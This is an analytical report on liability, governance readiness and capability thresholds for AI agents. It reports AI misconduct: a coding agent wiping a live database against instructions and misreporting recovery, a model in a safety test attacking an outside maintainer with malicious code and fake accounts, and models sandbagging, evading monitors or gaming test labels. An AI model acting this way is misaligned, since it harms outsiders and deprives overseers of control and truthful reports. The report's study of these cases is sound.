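*Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites a stronger claim, that accountability in a network of coordinating agents becomes functionally impossible to trace to any single entity. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), no user, developer or deployer has complete control of an agent, which makes it hard to blame one individual.

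These are good reasons to doubt that investigators will always find one culprit, but a harmed customer does not need one. The law can make one company compensate the customer and let it recover the money from the others, which leaves the problem of many hands for the companies to resolve. Singapore's IMDA similarly holds organisations accountable for the agents they deploy. This solution fails if nobody can identify the agent's owner, a concern that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* raises, but the retailer's customers know whose agent refused them.

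### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, this protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles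 Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the attention on them obscured what designers, managers and regulators had done. Case studies like hers show how this happens but not how often.

At the retailer, the employee who approves refunds above 200 euros is the most likely to be blamed. If the agent's request leaves out an important fact, the employee may well approve it, as reviewers in experiments often did, and the log will show the employee's name. Adding a human approver can therefore give a company someone to blame who has little control.

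### What courts have decided

So far, courts in Canada and Germany have not accepted the idea that a chatbot is responsible for itself. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel.

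Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, but did not examine how the airline had tested the chatbot, because the airline provided no information about the chatbot.

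Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments, used more of the responsibility-gap argument in court. Its chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither held. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of the company's defences.

| Aesthetify's defence | The court's answer |
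|---|---|
| The chatbot works autonomously | The company put it into operation and had enough influence over it |
| Nobody can tell what caused the wrong answers | The company decided to use the chatbot, however it reaches its answers |
| The errors were unforeseeable | Patients were bound to ask about qualifications, and the chatbot might invent an answer |
| An outside firm built it | The company answers for the contractors it uses |
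| People know that AI makes mistakes | Many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's |

After the complaint, the company added an instruction and a filter that stopped the false answers. The court took this as proof that the company had control all along. It ordered Aesthetify not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each culpable breach. Such an order does not require proof of fault, so a claim for damages might be harder to win. The court did not decide what happens when a user's leading questions provoke a false answer, which matters to a retailer whose customers may try to manipulate its agent. The judgment was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

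Another German court ruled against Google in June over false statements in its AI search summaries. ASIS International reports that the court found that a disclaimer telling users to check the information was not enough, and that Google said it would appeal. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court's view that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

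In a Chinese case with the opposite outcome, a chatbot promised a user named Liang 100,000 yuan if its information proved wrong, which it did. City News Service reports that a court of first instance rejected his claim for 9,999 yuan because an AI system cannot form a legally recognised intention and so cannot make a binding offer. This ruling and Moffatt conflict less than they appear to, because the Canadian tribunal compensated a customer for relying on misleading information about the airline's fares and did not enforce the chatbot's words as a contract.

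Unpredictable behaviour also becomes easier to foresee as examples accumulate. In April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, Cursor's support bot told a customer that each subscription was limited to one device, a policy that did not exist. A company that launches a support bot today would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of error.

### From statements to actions

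All of these cases are about what an AI system wrote. An agent that makes a payment or deletes something raises further legal questions, and there are fewer rulings on them.

US regulators and state lawmakers have moved in the same direction as the Canadian and German courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, explains that companies' liability under consumer protection law covers what their autonomous agents do, though criminal hacking laws may not extend as far. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". But DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) points out that defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. It found no US decision comparable to the Canadian and German chatbot cases.

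Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents like human representatives of whoever deploys them. The court in Hamm instead treated the chatbot as a technical tool. The two approaches usually give the same result, but they could differ when an agent exceeds its instructions. A company can sometimes disown an unauthorised deal made by a human representative, but would find it harder to disown one made by its software.

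The responsibility gap remains in law mainly where liability depends on negligence. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of an agent harming others. A company that took such care might owe nothing, leaving the victim to bear the loss. But in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

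### Missing evidence

For most customers of a known company, the harder problem may be getting evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, that customer may have no similar evidence and may never learn that the decision was wrong. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes certified records of what AI agents did, points out that safety rules are based on the assumption that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Without a record, investigators can't assign fault or explain the incident to the public.

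Missing evidence does not necessarily protect the deployer. Air Canada failed to provide the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal rejected that defence. The airline also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. Aesthetify argued that nobody could find the cause of its chatbot's errors, but this did not help it. But a deployer that wants its supplier to share the cost has to show what went wrong inside a product it cannot inspect.

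A developer may not know what role its AI system played in causing harm. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The US military was using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

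These statements show that a developer's chief executive may be unable to explain how a customer used the company's model, even after a disaster. They do not establish whether AI contributed to the deaths. The fact that a human made the final decision does not settle who was at fault either, because that depends on what the person could see and had time to check.

### Contracts and insurance

Contracts between companies determine who ultimately bears much of the loss. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic AI* describes suppliers that disclaim responsibility for how customers use their agents, which increasingly leaves the customer responsible. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, says that suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If the retailer pays its supplier 5,000 euros a month, it could recover at most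 60,000 euros under such a cap. If the agent wrongly paid out the daily maximum of 400,000 euros, the retailer would bear at least 340,000 euros.

Insurance may not cover harm caused by generative AI. American Banker reports that since 1 January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. Insurers can choose whether to add the exclusion, so a company has to check its own policy. The article also cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, which helps explain why insurers want the option.

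General liability policies mainly cover claims by other people, such as for injury or damage to property, so even without the exclusion they would not normally repay money that the retailer's own refund agent gave away. The exclusion matters more if the agent also gives safety advice about faulty products.

### Making developers liable

Lawmakers can also give victims a claim against the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims do not have to prove fault, as Insure Your Agent explains. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if a company refuses.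 This helps with both the negligence and evidence problems. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, so a customer who has only lost a refund would have to rely on other law.

In the United States, rules on developers' liability are still largely proposals. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies in a draft bill that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes how senators from both parties are seeking civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

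Some suppliers may already be liable under existing law. According to Insure Your Agent, a US court held in *Mobley v. Workday* in 2024 that a supplier whose AI screened job applicants for employers could be directly liable for discrimination.

The senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent harm. A developer can also correct a fault for all its customers at once, which no deployer can do. The main counterargument is that a developer does not control what others do with a general-purpose product. Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made this argument in 2024, when he opposed penalising a company for making a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Ferguson also warned of a chilling effect on innovation. The counterargument is strong when the deployer granted the permissions that led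 to the harm, but weak if the cause was an update that the deployer could neither see nor refuse.

### The refund agent after a faulty update

Suppose the supplier updates the model without notice, and the number of claims the agent wrongly pays rises from 20 to 60 a day, at an average of 75 euros each. The retailer's daily checks reveal the problem after six days, by which time the agent has made 360 wrong payments worth 27,000 euros. It would have made 120 of them at the old rate, so the update cost the retailer about 18,000 euros.

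The retailer bears this loss at first. It may have a legal right to reclaim the money, but pursuing 360 customers for 75 euros each could cost more than it recovers. If the update had caused wrong refusals instead, customers could have claimed against the retailer. The chatbot rulings suggest that blaming the supplier would have been a poor defence.

The supplier's liability cap of 60,000 euros does not limit a claim for 18,000. The retailer needs a contract that promised notice of updates or a fixed model version, and proof that the update caused the loss. Nobody can be sure that the update caused any particular wrong payment, because the old version made mistakes too. But if the retailer logged everything the agent read and can still use the old version, it can rerun all 360 requests on that version several times each. If the old version usually refuses about 240 of them, the retailer has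 strong evidence.

The manager in charge of the agent has to explain why the retailer took six days to notice the wrong payments, but only the supplier can explain what it changed in the model. If the supplier had promised to give notice of changes, it deserves most of the blame. If the contract allowed updates without notice, the retailer is also at fault for giving such a model the authority to make payments. The employees who check 100 cases a day would have seen only about three wrong payments among them, so blaming them for the delay would put responsibility on people who had little control over the failure.

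## How ready organisations are

The retailer can recover its losses from a faulty update only if it set up suitable logging and contract terms beforehand. Surveys suggest that many organisations have not done this, but most of these surveys rely only on leaders' ratings of their own organisations. Incidents show how controls perform under pressure, but only a few become public.

### Readiness, maturity, compliance and confidence

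Readiness for a particular system is different from maturity, compliance or confidence, though surveys often conflate them. Maturity is how developed an organisation's AI practices are in general, compliance is meeting the rules that apply, and confidence is what leaders believe about their own organisation. The retailer could have an excellent data department, break no law and employ confident managers, yet have nobody on the night shift who knows how to disconnect the refund agent from the payment system.

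*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* similarly separates compliance from governance, because a company can meet its obligations on paper even if nobody owns the agent, has approved its scope or can return it to an earlier version. Organisations with mature governance may not be ready for new systems either. The head of AI strategy at a large European bank told Deloitte that many organisations had built their governance for traditional AI models, so they had prepared "for a different future".

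*Beyond Model Readiness* assesses whether one institution is ready to use one system at a given scale, based on five conditions: approvals and working practices, data, human oversight, long-term funding, and the law. The framework comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs so that staff can refer those who may need help. The developers had an early model within two months, but collecting data from more schools took over six months longer because each site had to agree. The other analyses recordings of children reading aloud. Before wider use, reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigma, and a formal route for referrals.

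Both projects remained in limited use for reasons that testing the model would not have revealed. Two cases cannot show that these five conditions predict success. *Beyond Model Readiness* separates gaps that should stop a deployment from those that should restrict it or only need watching, and it sets no pass mark. For example, the retailer would have to stop the launch if it had no legal basis for sending customers' messages to the supplier, but a shortage of reviewers might only limit the agent to 100 requests a day.

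An academic survey also suggests that a single readiness score leaves out a lot of variation. For *Ready for What?* (2026), Wang, Adel and colleagues asked 982 people to rate how well prepared the wider community was for up to 17 challenges in AI and robotics. Only about a third of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people. When people rated a challenge one point more complex than they usually did, on a five-point scale, they rated readiness about 0.21 points lower. These ratings are the perceptions of people on an online research platform, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating them as audited capability.

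Many maturity models do little to help an organisation improve. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) reports that a review of 15 such models found 13 were designed to describe the current state, and only six gave guidance on how to advance. McClure and Gerdau are consultants who propose a model of their own.

### What the large surveys found

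Consulting firms and professional bodies produced many of the surveys cited in 2026. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 21% of companies reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, a figure that is widely quoted. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scores organisations in five areas, including risk management and control of agents. Neely gives the detailed results of EY's September survey in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (2026). Sim reports a poll by ISACA in *Why is The Gap Between AI Deployment and Responsible Governance Growing?*, and Pogorelec covers a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne.

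| Survey | Who answered | Main result | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries, August to September 2025 | 21% have a mature model for governing agents | A consultancy that advises on AI |
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations, December 2025 to January 2026 | Average maturity of 2.3, up from 2.0 | A consultancy that advises on AI |
| EY | 202 AI decision-makers at large US public companies | 98% have a formal AI policy, but 26% cannot detect unauthorised agents | A firm that sells assurance and advice |
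| ISACA | Over 600 IT and business professionals in Europe | 59% do not know how quickly they could halt an AI system | An association that sells training and certificates |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | 87% need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | No sponsor named; Pogorelec quotes the head of Avanade, an IT consultancy |

Nearly all of EY's respondents had a policy, but about half of those using agents had not adapted their governance to agents. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% knew their organisation had bypassed its own governance processes to deploy AI faster.

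In the ISACA poll, 42% of respondents were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. A fifth did not know who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm. More than half of the managers in the Vanson Bourne survey said their teams' AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. Among those that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.

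In December, EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) described a larger survey by EY and Oxford Economics of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. 41% said their organisation let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% said it let agents start financial transactions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. The retailer would be among the 21%, and whether it was also among the 6% would depend on controls such as its logs and its ability to reverse a payment.

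### How far to trust the figures

A firm that sells governance services benefits when clients think their governance is poor. This can influence what the firm asks in its surveys, though it does not make the figures false. Even a manager whose controls already work well could agree that their organisation needs a better way to approve and monitor AI. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% also said AI projects needed faster authorisation, so some of the dissatisfaction may be with slow approval rather than risk.

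Deloitte's 21% depends on what respondents understood by "mature". Deloitte later gave examples of mature capabilities, such as clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and full records of their actions, but these examples don't set a minimum standard. Two managers at the retailer could reasonably disagree about whether the refund agent's payment limit, logs and daily check of 100 cases count as mature.

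The same figure also covers companies that hardly use agents. Only 23% of Deloitte's respondents used them at least moderately. Based on the published totals, the share of these users that govern agents well could be anywhere from zero, if none of them has a mature model, to about 91%, if every company with a mature model is among them. The totals therefore cannot show how many of the companies that regularly use agents govern them badly.

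Other comparisons define adoption loosely and control strictly. In *Governance Arrived Too Late for Agentic AI*, the blogger elmerdata criticises coverage of a survey of 1,879 IT leaders by the software company OutSystems. Reports contrasted the 97% of organisations exploring agents with the 12% using a central platform to control them, a type of product OutSystems sells. But a company can explore agents without running any, and can govern them without a central platform. elmerdata considers 36%, the share with a centralised approach to governing agents, a fairer comparison. That figure still excludes the 41% that set rules project by project, an approach that may be enough for a company with two agents.

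Surveys can also appear to contradict each other because their respondents differ. In the EY and Oxford Economics survey, 65% of senior leaders said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. In the ISACA poll, only 21% said they could halt an AI system within half an hour, but 59% said they did not know, so about half of those who gave a definite answer chose half an hour or less. An IT professional may not know about a shutdown procedure that exists, and a senior leader may believe in one that nobody has tried, so an organisation can find out how quickly it can halt a system only by timing a real shutdown.

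The delay matters more for some agents than for others. The refund agent handles about 42 requests in half an hour, so it could wrongly pay out at most about 8,400 euros. An agent that can delete a database could do all its damage in the first second.

EY (2025) asked 975 executives in 21 countries to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers, whose job includes these risks, did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right, and an executive can rely on specialists who know more. Still, a knowledge test is better evidence than a confidence rating because it can show that respondents are wrong.

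Leaders' confidence that they could pass an audit is weaker evidence of readiness. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78% of 950 senior leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Among those at companies that had fully integrated AI, 74% had that confidence, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*. Nobody audited the companies to check these answers, so the integrated companies may have better controls or may only feel surer of themselves. Grant Thornton also sells audit and advisory services, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

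### Is governance improving?

Most of the available figures suggest slow improvement. The share of Deloitte's respondents who considered their organisation highly prepared on risk and governance rose by six percentage points in a year, to 30%. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that the number of respondents to a World Economic Forum survey who had processes for checking the security of AI tools nearly doubled in a year.

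McKinsey's increase from 2.0 to 2.3 is harder to interpret because the firm changed what it measured. The previous edition, *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, rated four areas from 0 to 4. The 2026 edition added control of agents, one of the weakest areas. If McKinsey averaged all five, the addition would have lowered the new score, so the older areas may have improved by more than 0.3. A different mix of companies could also explain some of the change.

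The technology company Cisco found the opposite trend in a survey of 7,985 senior leaders, cited by McClure and Gerdau, in which readiness on governance fell from 44% to 42%. The drop is small, and respondents may have become harder to satisfy as they learned more about the risks. To show that the gap between use and control is widening, researchers would have to track both in the same organisations and test the controls each time.

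### Independent evidence

Governments have less reason to exaggerate the problem. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology studied businesses, charities and educational institutions for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), with fieldwork between August and December 2025. A summary for businesses, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of these had security measures for its risks. A further third had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

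This survey includes very small firms, which the consultancies mostly ignore, but it groups businesses that were only considering AI with those using it. If half of the group were only considering it and had no measures yet, the rate among users would be 48% rather than 24%. The question also covered only cyber security, so a business with measures in place might never check whether its AI system's answers are right.

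*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that federal agencies reported more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023. It called on agencies to collect and apply lessons from past purchases. Another GAO report criticised the Small Business Administration (SBA) for reporting its AI use inconsistently. A 2022 law requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but FedScoop reports that the SBA first published one in March 2026.

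A late inventory is a compliance failure, and the agency may still have had good control over each system. But an organisation cannot assess an agent it does not know about. Deloitte found the same problem in its interviews with companies, where one AI leader had discovered that there was no clear list of the models and tools in use.

### What the surveys support

The most credible finding is that written policies are much more common than control over running agents. Respondents usually have a reason to present their employer well, yet a quarter of the 202 in EY's survey admitted they could not detect unauthorised agents. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so the true share could be from a fifth to a third. It is unlikely to be negligible among companies like those surveyed.

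According to Neely, 92% of the organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions. The 92% would presumably include an organisation that found one problem in ten reviews, and companies may choose their riskiest projects for review. Even so, the result gives a company that has never reviewed its agents little reason to assume they are fine.

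In some organisations, governance affects how AI projects run. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) describes a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which 96% of respondents said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. Delay is a drawback, but it would not have happened if nobody had followed the rules.

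Organisations with clear accountability for AI tend to have better practices. McKinsey's average score was 2.6 where a specific function, such as an AI governance team or internal audit, oversaw responsible AI, and 1.8 where no function was clearly accountable. The data do not show which came first, and a company that already takes governance seriously is more likely to appoint someone to oversee it.

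These surveys show that many organisations cannot demonstrate their readiness. They do not show what share is unready, because readiness depends on the system. A company that does not know whether it can halt an agent is not ready to give that agent access to payments, though it may be ready to let staff use AI to draft letters.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It still ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also incorrectly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

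The clearest failure was in permissions. The ban on changes was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company responded by separating the databases agents use during development from live ones, a long-standing practice in software engineering.

Human oversight failed too. Lemkin was following the project closely, but nothing forced the agent to wait for his approval, so he learned of the deletion only afterwards. Accountability worked better, since Masad responded publicly within days and offered a refund. Public accounts do not show how Replit had tested the agent. A trial on a copied database, with the same ban in place, could have revealed the weakness.

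Programs have been able to delete databases for decades, so the Replit incident involved no new capability. Nine months later, a coding agent from a different company deleted PocketOS's live database, although the lesson from Replit was already public.

### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving advice that would break the law if followed. According to its answers, landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash.

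This was mainly a failure of validation. The correct answers were in the city's own laws, so officials could have asked the chatbot a few dozen common questions and had lawyers check its responses. Tighter permissions would have helped little, because the chatbot only gave information. Its errors about housing law did not result from any new ability.

Oversight was also weak, since the public learned of the errors from reporters. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that technology has to run in a real environment for its faults to be fixed. Adams answered publicly for the decision, but a shop owner who followed the chatbot's advice could have faced a penalty, so the risk of this live test fell on people who had not chosen to run it.

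### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, while the AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), states that no harm resulted.

Permissions failed here, even though the institute specialises in testing AI. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Switching off safeguards makes sense when testing what a model can do, but it makes other barriers more important. The same behaviour would have reached nobody outside if the test had run in a sealed copy of the internet.

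When the institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The model's answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. An organisation therefore cannot validate an agent by asking it what it would do or what is right. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes their improvement harder to interpret.

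Oversight did not prevent the model from reaching an outsider. The record on accountability is better, because the institute and Anthropic both published investigations, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The model's ability to attack software was presumably expected, since a cyber test exists to measure it, but the test's design failed to stop the model from using that ability against someone outside the test.

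### What published incidents leave out

These incidents became public because Lemkin was already posting about his project, reporters were testing New York's chatbot, and a public institute chose to publish its findings. A company that corrects a bad payment has no reason to tell anyone, and an agent that works well for a year rarely makes the news. Published incidents can therefore show how controls fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

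The three well-known cases may also understate how often new capabilities cause harm. A deleted database is obvious, and investigators can trace it to a command. If an agent gained an ability that nobody had thought to monitor, the organisation might not notice the harm, or might blame something else. None of the three cases involved a surprising new ability, but that is only weak evidence that such abilities seldom cause harm.

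Surveys cannot supply the missing rate, because their results depend on what counts as an incident. About 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident to McKinsey. In EY's September survey, 36% reported one with material negative effects. EY and Oxford Economics asked about any problem or near miss with an agent that required someone to intervene or correct it, and 99% reported at least one in the past year. The refund agent's 20 daily errors might count only under the last definition, and a wrong refusal would not count under any of them if the customer never complained.

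## Capability thresholds at AI developers and in law

The largest AI developers try to detect dangerous abilities before they cause harm and show up in incident counts. They name a dangerous ability in advance, test new models for it at set points, and decide what level of ability will trigger safeguards or a halt. That level is called a capability threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks of this kind, and lawmakers have borrowed from them.

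### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical level. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
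- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI then goes through four steps:

1. It runs automated tests on each new model before release. Every test has a score, fixed beforehand, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version that rarely refuses requests, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. Experts can investigate further if the results are unclear.
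2. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse it.
4. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must achieve, the framework's instruction is to "halt further development".

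### What happened when Astra reached the threshold

During a cyber test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Soon afterwards a different model, Astra, did unusually well in OpenAI's internal evaluations. The dates below come from four OpenAI documents published in 2026: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview*.

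| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
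| 3 September | Released Astra |

The evidence for the Critical finding is strong but mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Some of those flaws may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI did not use that result to argue for a lower rating, though it could have.

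OpenAI's response is harder to assess. The company continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and released Astra 27 days after the first warning. The framework allows this once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the published version contains no such standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out the omission. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. Outsiders could therefore check Astra's abilities, but not its safeguards, against criteria set in 2025.

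OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It is difficult to say how much of the added computing use and delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in and links the two-week pause to that incident.

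### Abilities that nobody listed

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, out of reach with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. This objection is serious for emergent capabilities, because the most surprising ability is likely to be one that nobody thought to name.

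OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it is still studying and can later move to full tracking. These include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, hide abilities from testers, and copy itself to other computers. The framework also covers small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability, but someone has to notice the gain first.

A list of tracked abilities also reflects choices about what counts as dangerous. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria, and now handles it through product rules and misuse investigations. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements, includes a section on harmful manipulation. Some abilities also fit the definitions badly. Neither of the two conditions for a Critical model obviously covers a new mathematical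 attack on a cipher, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

### Tests that fail to draw an ability out

A model can have a listed ability and still pass the tests if the testers don't find the right prompt or tool. OpenAI accepts this and treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A model's test score can depend heavily on how the developer counts refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48% on a set of questions about errors in laboratory work, or 63% after adjusting for the questions it refused. Both scores are above the warning level of 36%, so the adjustment did not change the outcome here, but it could for a model closer to that level.

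The right threshold can be uncertain. For a new test of predictions about a human protein, OpenAI chose a warning score of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and described setting it as difficult. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI retired an older biology test partly because some unfinished versions of the model had used a label containing "single_true" in the test software to infer how many correct answers each question had. It also retired two cyber tests that had become too easy.

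A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This offers some reassurance about how Astra tends to behave, but much less about whether a low score proves that it lacks an ability. The framework's remedy is either to find a testing method that overcomes deliberate underperformance or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

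### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group, receive its recommendation and decide whether to release the model. A delay costs the company money and may help its rivals, so the leaders have an incentive to approve the release.

Anthropic's policy shows how that pressure can change a commitment. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

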